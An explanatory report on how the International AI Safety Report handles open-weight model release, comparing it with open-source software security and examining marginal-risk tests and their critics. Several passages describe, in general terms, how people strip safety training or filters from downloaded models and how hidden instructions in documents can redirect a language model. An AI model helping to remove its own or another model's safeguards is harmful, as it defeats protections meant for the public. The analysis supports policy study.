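# Open-source software precedents and marginal risk in the International AI Safety Report

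## What does the Report say about releasing model weights?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model over enormous amounts of data and adjusting them step by step to improve its performance. Training is the expensive part. Afterwards, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without asking its developer. They can also fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does.

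Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever its licence. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service or not at all. "Open-source" is a narrower term than "open-weight". An open-source model comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it, though people still dispute which parts (weights, code, training data) a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but most specialists do not count them as open source because their licence terms are restrictive and Meta does not publish the training code.

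The International AI Safety Report discusses at some length whether developers should publish model weights. It summarises for governments what researchers know about the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of tasks.

### Who writes the Report

At the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the work since. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim version with 75 contributing experts, came out in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February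 2026. About 30 governments, the European Union and the United Nations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts.

The panel advises the writers, who have full discretion over the content. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, but a disclaimer in each edition says it may not represent his views or those of any other contributor or government. Both full editions also say they make no specific policy recommendations. So when the Report describes a consensus about open weights, it is making a claim about what researchers think rather than stating a position endorsed by thirty governments.

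Several people with published positions on open release worked on the Report. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, the first two authors of the 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, were in the writing group for both full editions. So was Elizabeth Seger, first author of a 2023 paper that is warier of open release. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the 2024 paper, was a senior adviser to both editions. Bommasani and Narayanan had also worked on the interim report, but Kapoor and Seger had not. The contributor lists do not match people to sections, so readers cannot tell from them who drafted the passages on open weights.

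Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but companies later reviewed the first edition. They included Meta and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts downloadable models, as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leading models are closed.

The *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is separate from the Report, not a third edition of it. The two are easy to confuse because the panel has a similar task and Bengio co-chairs it, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) notes.

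### The interim report of May 2024

In his foreword to the first edition, Bengio lists open-weight models among the topics added since the interim report. The interim report already had a paragraph on the subject, in a discussion of technical factors that raise many risks at once, which briefly states most of the later position. Once a developer has released a model openly, nobody can practically erase it, but more people can look for its faults, and a customised version may lack a flaw that the original has. The interim report adds that neither repairs nor customising will stop a person who means to do harm.

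The Report says that the risk of deliberate misuse depends on a model's marginal risk compared with available closed models and with other technologies such as internet search. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds compared with a stated baseline, an idea for which the Report cites the Kapoor paper. The Report makes this claim in one unqualified sentence and doesn't say how many experts agree. It also declines to assess the overall impact of open-source models.

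### The first edition, January 2025

Section 2.4 of the first edition begins by describing release as a matter of degree. A table adapted from work by Bommasani and co-authors lists seven levels of release. Two involve an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
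| Hosted | Use the model through one application | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model to their needs | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it themselves | Llama 3 (Meta), Mixtral (Mistral) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Run the training code too, within licence terms | BLOOM (BigScience) |
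| Fully open | Use and change everything freely | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

The most important division in the table is between the fourth and fifth rows. In the first four rows, the developer can still monitor use and withdraw or update the model. From the fifth row down, the developer has little control beyond licence terms, which the Report describes as a legal barrier, not a physical one. Fear of liability will deter some people, but others will ignore the licence.

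The case for release starts with the cost of training. Google's Gemini took an estimated $191 million in computing alone, and the first edition cites a projection that the most expensive single model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Very few organisations can afford that. Published weights let others build on a finished model, so speakers of a minority language, for example, can fine-tune one to work better in that language. They also let many more researchers examine the model for weaknesses. The Report mentions only in passing that releasing the weights alone is enough to create many of the risks of openness, while the full benefits also require training data, code and documentation.

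The first risk of releasing weights that the Report discusses is misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters around them. Someone who has the weights can remove these protections or fine-tune the model to be good at a harmful task. The Report names chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fake sexual images and political disinformation as possible uses. Weaknesses that attackers find in an open model may also work against closed models.

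Flaws also spread without anyone intending harm, because every product built on a model inherits its biases and security holes. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. The first edition also describes an offsetting benefit of open weights, that more people may spot the flaw, but it does not try to determine which effect is bigger.

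Developers cannot take back model weights once they have released them. Hosting platforms can remove a model, which deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find another copy, since even Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, fits on a USB stick. Irreversibility does not make a release dangerous in itself, but it means that developers cannot undo a release if they misjudged the danger.

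The Report describes the effect of releasing model weights on competition as uncertain, and calls this a key gap in the evidence. Free weights help small firms that build applications. They could either increase or reduce competition among the companies that train the models, because a large developer whose model becomes the industry standard can use outsiders' improvements in its own products for free and recruit from the people who made them.

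The International AI Safety Report says a "high-level consensus" has emerged since the interim report that people should evaluate the risks of openness in terms of marginal risk. It adds that someone must first set a tolerable level of total risk. Otherwise, a series of small increases, each acceptable compared with the last, could end in the release of something unacceptably dangerous, which the Report calls the "boiling frog" problem.

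The section closes with challenges for policymakers:

- finding evidence of marginal risk where it is uncertain
- watching how risks change as the technology develops
- recognising that some rules are unenforceable for open models, such as a duty to watermark generated text
- knowing which interventions are technically feasible (restrictions on fine-tuning are not)
- analysing what regulation of releases would itself do, for good and ill
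- weighing marginal risks against marginal benefits

The first item acknowledges that most current research does not evaluate the marginal risk of open models at all. Experts had therefore agreed on what to measure before many of them had measured it, so the consensus is more limited than it sounds and covers only how to frame the question. On the last item, the first edition says that governments will probably reach different answers depending on their priorities, and that no single answer is correct.

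### What changed by February 2026

The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter document published between the two editions, covers safeguards and risk management. Its passage on open-weight models focuses on how hard they are to control after release and does not use the marginal-risk test. It reports that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could undo some techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The update calls the available protections "immature".

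The second edition takes a similar approach. It moves open weights from the chapter on risks to the one on risk management, as section 3.4. It keeps much of the content, including the benefits for poorer users, the ease of removing safeguards and the impossibility of recall, but drops the discussion of competition. The question of whether technical protections against misuse work in the real world replaces competition as the main gap in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report one promising result, that filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

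The 2026 Report gives marginal risk less weight than the 2025 edition did. It drops the claim of consensus and describes comparing a release with what already exists as "one approach", which it calls "complex in practice" because a model's effects after release depend so much on context. The warning about accumulating risk has become more prominent. In 2025 it came late in the section, and the box of key points at the top presented the consensus without it, but the 2026 box includes it. The wording of the baseline also changes slightly. The 2025 edition gives closed models and other technologies as examples of what to compare a release with, while the 2026 edition refers to "existing models" in general, which includes open-weight models already in circulation.

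The "Updates" part of Section 3.4 does not explain the change. It covers only the narrowing capability gap between open and closed models and does not mention the missing reference to consensus. The reservations were already there in 2025, so the simplest reading is that the writers still think the comparison is useful but are less willing to rest the argument on it. The smaller gap gives them some reason for this, since a mistaken release matters more when the released model is nearly as capable as the best closed ones. It would be rash to conclude from the omission that experts had stopped agreeing.

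The second edition is also firmer about developers' obligations. To avoid catastrophic harm, it says, developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", and the evaluation should include extra tests that allow for bad actors fine-tuning the model and removing its protections. This comes close to the kind of recommendation that the Report says it does not make. One can defend it as advice to companies rather than a policy for governments, or as a conditional claim that developers who want to avoid catastrophe should test first. Either way it requires little, because it doesn't specify which test results should stop a release or who should decide. For models too weak to be dangerous, the Report accepts that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much total risk decision-makers are willing to accept. It leaves open whether some open-weight models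 should face special requirements or receive special exemptions.

### The Report and the wider debate

The interim version of the Report prints the objections of panel members who still disagreed with the near-final draft. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland recorded any, and none concerned open release. He found the report's tone excessively negative and asked for more on societal effects and human rights.

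Outside the Report, people take stronger positions. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and her co-authors describe the concerns of those who favour openness, who fear that restricting access stifles innovation, shuts out external oversight and leaves a few laboratories in control of AI's future. They take these concerns seriously, but argue that open release will tend to carry greater risk than access through an API, and that the benefits of open-source software will not automatically carry over to advanced AI.

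*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and on context. The tiers resemble the range of options in the Report's table, but they would set rules for developers, while the table only describes current practice.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that open weights bring clear benefits, including for safety research, and calls for cost-benefit analysis instead of a standing commitment to publish. But it calls it irresponsible to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Its example is a model with expert-level knowledge of virology, which could let people without expertise engineer a catastrophic weapon. On this view, a sufficiently bad test result is enough to rule out release, whereas the second edition of the Report calls for the test but leaves the decision to others.

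## What does the Report take from open-source software, and does the comparison hold?

Open-source software comes with its source code, the readable text that programmers write, and with permission to use, change and share it. The Linux operating system and the Firefox web browser are well-known examples. Programmers have argued for decades about whether publishing code makes software safer, and the 2025 edition of the Report draws on their experience when it discusses open-weight models. It borrows most explicitly in its table of release levels, where one column pairs each level with a kind of software.

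| Level of access to the model | Software counterpart |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | A hedge fund's private trading algorithms |
| Hosted | Google Docs |
| API | Website builders such as Squarespace |
| API with fine-tuning | Salesforce's development platform |
| Open-weight | Microsoft Word |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Unreal Engine |
| Fully open | Linux, Firefox |

The column places an open-weight model such as Llama 3 beside Microsoft Word, two rows away from Linux. The comparison with Word is partly right. Microsoft sells Word in a form that computers can run but keeps the source code, and Meta likewise publishes weights that run but keeps the data and code that produced them. The match is otherwise poor, because few customers could change how Word works even if the licence let them, whereas anyone with some skill and a rented computer can fine-tune Llama 3. People who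 download the weights can do far more with the model than customers can do with Word, but they learn far less about how Meta made it than readers of Linux's code learn about Linux.

Four passages in the text of the 2025 edition also reflect experience with software. One is the claim that more reviewers find more flaws, for which the edition cites *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* (Cable and Black, 2024), an essay by two officials of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Another is the warning that people may not install a corrected version of a model. Software has long had the same problem, though the edition doesn't draw the parallel.

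The edition also cites a 2021 study for the European Commission by Knut Blind and co-authors, which estimated that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 yielded €65–95 billion for the economy. The Report suggests that open-weight AI might have a similar impact if it comes with an open-source licence, a condition that Llama does not meet. Cable and Black cite a different paper, which puts the cost of producing the world's open-source software at $4.15 billion and its value at $8.8 trillion, a return of about 2,100 to one. The returns differ so widely because the two studies measure different things. Neither is much use for estimating the return on AI models, because their main cost is the training run.

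The last point the Report takes from open-source software concerns market power. It comes from *How open-source software shapes AI policy* (2021), Alex Engler's essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Engler writes about TensorFlow and PyTorch, free toolkits from Google and Facebook that programmers use to build and train models. Google employed the overwhelming majority of TensorFlow's most prolific contributors, and Facebook employed almost all of PyTorch's core developers, so the companies kept control of the code they had given away. In return for releasing it, they got other people's research, recruits already trained on their tools, and prestige.

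The 2025 edition applies this argument to Llama, which it describes as quickly becoming a standard. But Engler writes about toolkits rather than model weights. Switching language models usually takes a firm less work than leaving PyTorch, which requires rewriting a good deal of code. Llama also lost its lead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Chinese developers have become "particularly important" providers of open weights, and by August 2025 an Alibaba model was the top open-weight entry on a widely used leaderboard.

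The 2026 edition drops much of this material. It keeps the seven levels of release but not the software column, and it omits both the economic estimate and Engler. It still cites Cable and Black on the benefit of having more people study a model, but adds that these people are "not guaranteed" to find its flaws. It supports that caveat with work on corporate power in open AI and a study of how 14 open language-model projects operate. The edition does not explain the cuts. The remaining comparison is mostly about security, where people in software have the most experience and the disagreement is sharpest.

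### Why software security came to favour openness

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program or break into the computer running it. Announcing one publicly warns users and pushes the manufacturer to fix it, but it also shows attackers what to exploit. Researchers therefore commonly tell the manufacturer first, allow time for a repair (a "patch"), and then publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this practice tends to favour defenders. Vulnerabilities are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well discover one without help. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe also cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that an army learns little from outsiders by publishing the location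 of its land mines, whereas a software company could not keep its flaws secret for long, and news of a flaw prompts programmers to fix the code.

A related dispute concerns tools that both attackers and defenders can use. Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made attacks, which companies run against their own networks to see what gets through. A fuzzer feeds a program malformed input until it crashes, which often exposes a vulnerability. Cable and Black describe a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get them anyway. They infer that society can benefit from dual-use AI in the same way, while admitting that nobody can foresee all its uses. Their essay cites the profession's judgement but offers no measurements. That judgement deserves weight, but it depends on defenders being able to fix the flaws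 these tools find, as companies that test themselves with Metasploit usually can.

Linus's law, named after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, holds that many readers make code safer, but making code public does not ensure that anyone reads it. Heartbleed, a vulnerability in a widely used encryption library called OpenSSL, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), government agencies that examined critical open-source projects found that most potentially contained memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program uses a computer's memory. Advisers writing for CISA (2024) complained of "willful ignorance" about the security of the components that programmers build into their products.

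The XZ Utils backdoor is a good test of the claim, although neither edition of the Report uses it in the section on open weights. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many versions of Linux rely on. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years and gained a share of control over it. In early 2024, this person hid code in two releases that could have given them access to a large number of servers. Nobody caught it by reading the code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 when he investigated why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Most Linux users had not yet received the affected versions.

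Both sides can cite this case. Freund was able to trace the delay because so much of the code was public, and volunteers and companies removed the backdoor within days. But the discovery was lucky, and the attacker had carefully hidden the malicious program inside test files of raw data, which a person cannot usefully read. A script that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public source code repository. Openness protected XZ Utils where people could read the files, but most of what a developer publishes with an open-weight model is like the test files, which people cannot usefully read.

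### Reading and repairing a model

Llama-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers. A programmer who suspects a fault in Linux can look for the lines responsible, but no one can find the numbers that make a model give a dangerous answer by reading through the file. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, are working on the problem, but according to the 2026 edition, developers have so far made little use of their techniques in products.

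Outsiders with the weights can still learn a lot by questioning the model, altering it and measuring what changes. Seger and her co-authors have doubts about the software comparison, but they think openness helps most by allowing such experiments. They divide a model's problems into discrete bugs, such as a login error or leaked data, and complex ones, such as an ability that appears only after someone has modified the model. A developer can usually fix a discrete bug in-house and can pay outsiders to report more of them. Complex problems require many people to try many modifications, which is hard to arrange without giving them deep access. So the case for more reviewers may be stronger for models than the Linux precedent suggests, provided that reviewing a model means experimenting on it rather than reading it.

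Having many people look for problems does not guarantee that they will find new ones. Seger and her co-authors describe a contest in which OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for reports of safety problems in ChatGPT. OpenAI received more than 1,500 entries but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed. However, the contestants did not have the model's weights, so the result is weak evidence of what they might have found with them.

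Software repair is harder to apply to AI models. A software patch replaces a few faulty lines and leaves the rest alone, but a model has no such lines, so its developer must train it further or surround it with filters. Users can soon remove filters from a model they have downloaded. According to Seger and her co-authors, users could disable the filter on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Training a model to forget something dangerous ("unlearning") would be closer to a true patch, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable unlearning methods as something researchers need to develop.

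Even a good fix has to reach users. Seger and her co-authors point out that people often fail to update ordinary software, sometimes because they don't know a patch exists and sometimes because the new version conflicts with their other programs. With models, many users also have a reason to refuse the update.

A security patch protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model usually removes a capability. Someone who wants to make nude art with an image generator, to use their example, will keep the old version, and so will someone with criminal plans.

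Open-source software and model weights are most alike in that neither can be recalled once published, but their old copies age differently. An old copy of OpenSSL mainly endangers the people who still run it and those who rely on them. The attacks in an old copy of Metasploit become less effective as defenders patch the targets. An old model that writes convincing fraudulent letters will keep working for as long as people believe the letters.

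### Who gains from publication?

AI researchers began borrowing from software security well before the Report did. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English, and held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI borrowed a software security term, "responsible disclosure", to describe its experiment with gradual release. Its critics also drew on software security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, justified publishing his own team's model by comparing it to information security research. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who had rebuilt GPT-2, objected that people who find software vulnerabilities often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several.

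Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly in response to this debate. They argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) depends on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether it can use it. The balance also depends on how many defenders will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be spread. These conditions favour publication for software vulnerabilities, but not for knowledge such as the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, which does not help defenders build better bunkers.

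AI often does badly too, they argue, because it imitates people and so exploits the way people deal with one another. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The fraud exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful and can't be patched by any company. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that others could study it, found that articles which slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them.

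Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have produced it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". They note that, for model weights, this group includes people who cannot pay for training. That weakens the argument that attackers will get the technology anyway. A competent hacker may find a software flaw without help, but very few criminals could train a leading model. Another company might still publish a similar model next month, but Shevlane and Dafoe think a developer should set that possibility aside and ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

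Their conclusion is tentative. They expect publication to do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often in AI than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of openness, which might outweigh the harm. The paper, from 2020, also makes a conceptual argument and does not count attacks, and the main mechanism it describes does not apply to every kind of misuse. When someone uses a model to break into computers, the weakness is a software flaw that the defender can patch. By their reasoning, the software precedent should apply better to cyberattacks than to fraud or biological weapons, provided patches arrive faster than attacks.

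Seger and her co-authors adopt this framework and add reasons specific to models. Developers do not understand their models well enough to locate the source of a fault. Biases learned from the training data may be impossible to remove entirely. A language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a document, so such attacks may have no quick fix. They too call the conclusion tentative, and expect the balance to vary from model to model.

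The 2026 edition cites Shevlane and Dafoe, alongside Cable and Black, to support the statement that open weights let more people study and improve a model. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication can help defenders, but the main purpose of their paper is to warn AI researchers against relying on the software precedent, and the sentence citing it omits that warning.

### The case that the comparison holds

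Many people who work on software security see less difference between AI and other software. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, another CISA essay, by Lai and Spring, says that AI "is a type of software system" and that its manufacturers, like any others, should build in security from the start. Ramaswami (2024), in *How We Can Learn from Open Source Software*, finds the dispute over open and closed models much like the older one over open and closed software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) announces an alliance with the chipmaker NVIDIA and others to make open models safer to build and use, and to give defenders greater visibility and control. The foundation exists to support open-source projects, so it can be expected to favour open models, but its point about control is sound. A hospital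 that runs a model on its own machines can inspect and restrict the model's behaviour and keep patient records on site.

Cable and Black offer a more careful defence because they separate harms that the person running the model wants, such as a cyberattack or a fake sexual image, from harms that this person wants to avoid, such as a security hole in a model that a power company uses. They concede that malicious users will get round many protections against the first kind, and look instead to filtered training data, support for victims and more secure software. Their case for learning from open source is strongest for unwanted harms, where the user has good reason to look for flaws and install fixes. This distinction explains much of their disagreement with Shevlane and Dafoe, whose paper deals almost entirely with deliberate misuse.

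Even for unwanted harms, Cable and Black caution that users have only a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate a model's vulnerabilities when its developer publishes the weights and training code but not the training data. CISA has since included this concern in its July 2026 guidance to federal agencies. The guidance tells them to approach "open source" AI differently from other open-source software, because the licences do not require enough transparency to judge whether a system is trustworthy, as CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* reports. An agency that cannot find out how a developer trained a model should treat it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Black, who has left CISA, welcomed the guidance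 and singled out its warnings about unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks.

This again groups most open-weight models with Microsoft Word, as the 2025 edition did in a column that the next edition removed. If a developer also published the training data, the model would be more like Linux, and a cautious user could check it for hidden faults. Publishing the data would not stop a malicious user, who already has the weights.

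## How is marginal risk assessed, and what are the objections?

Someone who downloads a model's weights may gain a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what they could already do without them. Marginal risk is the difference between the two situations:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline*

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the risk at a baseline, which might be the internet without AI, closed models, or the open-weight models already in circulation. If a model repeats biological facts that anyone can read on Wikipedia, its marginal risk compared with the internet is close to zero, however alarming the facts are. People disagree about how to estimate the two risks, which baseline to use, and whether a small difference is enough to justify releasing a model.

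### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for estimating the marginal risk of one kind of misuse at a time. They adapted it from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how, so the Report's test for openness also owes something to software. An analyst who wanted to assess spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to one victim) would go through these steps:

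1. Describe the threat, including how the fraud would work, who would commit it and what resources they would have.
2. Establish how much spear-phishing already happens without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences or adapt old ones.
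6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

The subtraction happens at the fourth step. An open-weight model may write excellent fraudulent emails and still add little risk, if filters catch them as easily as human-written ones. A model may also add risk without enabling anything new. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which could overwhelm the police who investigate such crimes. They also allow hypothetical baselines, such as releasing the same model through an API. An analyst using that baseline has to check how well the API's safeguards work, because people get round those too.

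In the fifth step, Kapoor and colleagues want the analyst to consider how defenders can use open-weight models themselves, for instance to improve fuzzers or detect disinformation, which makes the result a forecast. When they tried the method on two kinds of misuse, they found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a considerable one for fake intimate images.

They also used the steps to score seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found six of them incomplete. Four of the seven, on spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The study on cyberattacks was the 2023 paper by Seger and her co-authors. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it does not show on its own that open models have increased the risk to society. That caution is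 fair, since the seven studies were written before the procedure was published.

A study that fails to show an added risk also does not show that the risk is small. The effect of missing research therefore depends on who has to supply the evidence. It favours release if governments may restrict a model only after someone has demonstrated marginal risk, and caution if developers must first demonstrate that the marginal risk is low. The six steps do not settle which rule to adopt.

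Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method cannot weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, so they say it is not a complete guide to release decisions. It covers only dangers that people have already thought of. It can show that developers and social media platforms need to work together, but cannot make them do so. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that AI systems might seize power from humans, which they call speculative. Their definition also covers only intentional misuse, so it leaves out accidents, such as a hidden fault that spreads to every product built on a model. The Report's definition has no such restriction.

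### Where the consensus came from

The 2025 edition bases its claim that a "high-level consensus" had emerged on three publications from 2024. The most substantial is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The agency wrote it because a presidential order required a report on the subject. It asked for public comments and found that commenters "generally agreed" that an analysis of marginal risks and benefits was appropriate.

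A footnote quotes 17 of these comments. Several came from companies with a stake in the outcome, including Meta, which publishes weights, and GitHub, which hosts open projects. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats, also endorsed the idea. The commenters drew very different conclusions from the idea. Databricks, a software company, thought the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks and that developers should be free to publish even the most advanced weights. A group of researchers, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, wanted federal agencies to conduct and fund marginal-risk assessments. Commenters also differed on the baseline. Meta proposed comparing open models with closed ones and with older technologies, while the Center for Democracy and Technology added smaller AI models, which governments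 would find much harder to control.

The second source is a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, whose subtitle includes "Emerging Consensus and Key Questions". The third is *Open Horizons* (2024), which Elizabeth Seger and B. O'Dell wrote for Demos, a British think tank. It draws on a workshop of experts in June 2024, according to OpenMined, an organisation that took part.

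The three sources are less independent than they look. Seger co-wrote both think-tank papers and belonged to the writing group of the 2025 edition. Deborah Raji, another author of the Carnegie paper, was in that group too. Two of Kapoor's co-authors, Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, helped to write the Carnegie paper, and Bommasani led one of the comments that the NTIA quotes. The consensus could still be right, and it is some evidence for the shared framing that Seger, who had argued that open release was the riskier course, agreed on it with people on the other side. But the sources show agreement within a fairly small group that published in the United States and Britain, and they are not a survey of the field.

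The NTIA's version of the test is also stricter than the Report's. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and from less capable AI, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency admits that current evidence makes such risks hard to assess. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify holding back a model may arrive only after its release. The agency says the comparison is meant to stop governments from treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives, and warns that it does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model just because other unsafe ones exist.

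### How small increases accumulate

The "boiling frog" objection is that risk can build up when many developers pass the same test in turn. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of some catastrophe is 1% a year, and that each of ten successive releases raises that chance by a tenth. The yearly risk then grows to 1% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6%.

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release |
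|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – |
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 percentage points |
| 5 | 1.61% | 0.15 percentage points |
| 7 | 1.95% | 0.18 percentage points |
| 8 | 2.14% | 0.19 percentage points |
| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 percentage points |

Each release adds less than a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, but together they turn a catastrophe that would happen about once in 100 years into one that would happen about once in 39. The example assumes that every release increases the risk. Ten models that offer criminals nothing beyond what they can already download would not increase it.

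In the first edition, Bengio cites Seger and O'Dell for this objection, which is the main qualification to the consensus. Their work is also one of the sources for that consensus. The edition proposes setting a limit on total risk first. In the example, a 2% limit would allow the first seven releases but not the eighth.

A limit on total risk would stop the accumulation, but it gives up much of the marginal test's convenience. People use relative comparisons largely because total risk is hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. A 2% limit is useful only if someone can tell 1.95% from 2.14%, which nobody can do for these risks. The limit also raises a fairness problem, because the eighth developer has to hold back a model that raises the risk by the same proportion as the first developer's model did.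 Someone with authority over all the developers would have to decide who may use the remaining allowance.

The first edition's other answer is to strengthen society's defences, so that the marginal risk of new models stays low even as they become more capable. In the example, better defences would have to cut the risk by about 9% after every release to hold it at 1%. That might be realistic for cyberattacks, where defenders can patch their software, but much less so where a defence takes years to build. Unlike a limit on total risk, stronger defences do not require anyone to measure the total precisely first.

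### Which baseline?

Alaga and Chen, whom the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites on accumulation, trace the problem to the choice of baseline. Their paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as a world that already contains the most dangerous models available.

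The two baselines can give very different figures for the same release. In the invented example, the tenth release adds 0.24 percentage points to the yearly risk when measured against the nine models before it. Measured against the world before any of them, the yearly risk after the tenth release is 1.59 points higher. The tenth developer needs the smaller figure to know what its own decision changes, if the other nine models cannot be recalled. The larger figure is the combined increase from all ten releases, and a government could use it to notice that risk is accumulating. Because a post-AI baseline rises with every release, a developer who uses only that baseline will never see the total increase.

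Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant. They recommend that developers name the baseline, disclose more about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Publishing both figures would easily satisfy the first recommendation. The wording in the 2026 edition of the Report, "existing models or other technologies", covers both baselines without specifying which one applies.

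### When a competitor sets the baseline

The choice matters most when a company uses the comparison to decide how well to protect its own model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

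The rules differed. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did lower them, it would also press the US government to act. OpenAI set more conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It would have to confirm rigorously that a rival's model was dangerous and less well protected, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this rule would exempt any model with an equally dangerous rival, though Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied it.

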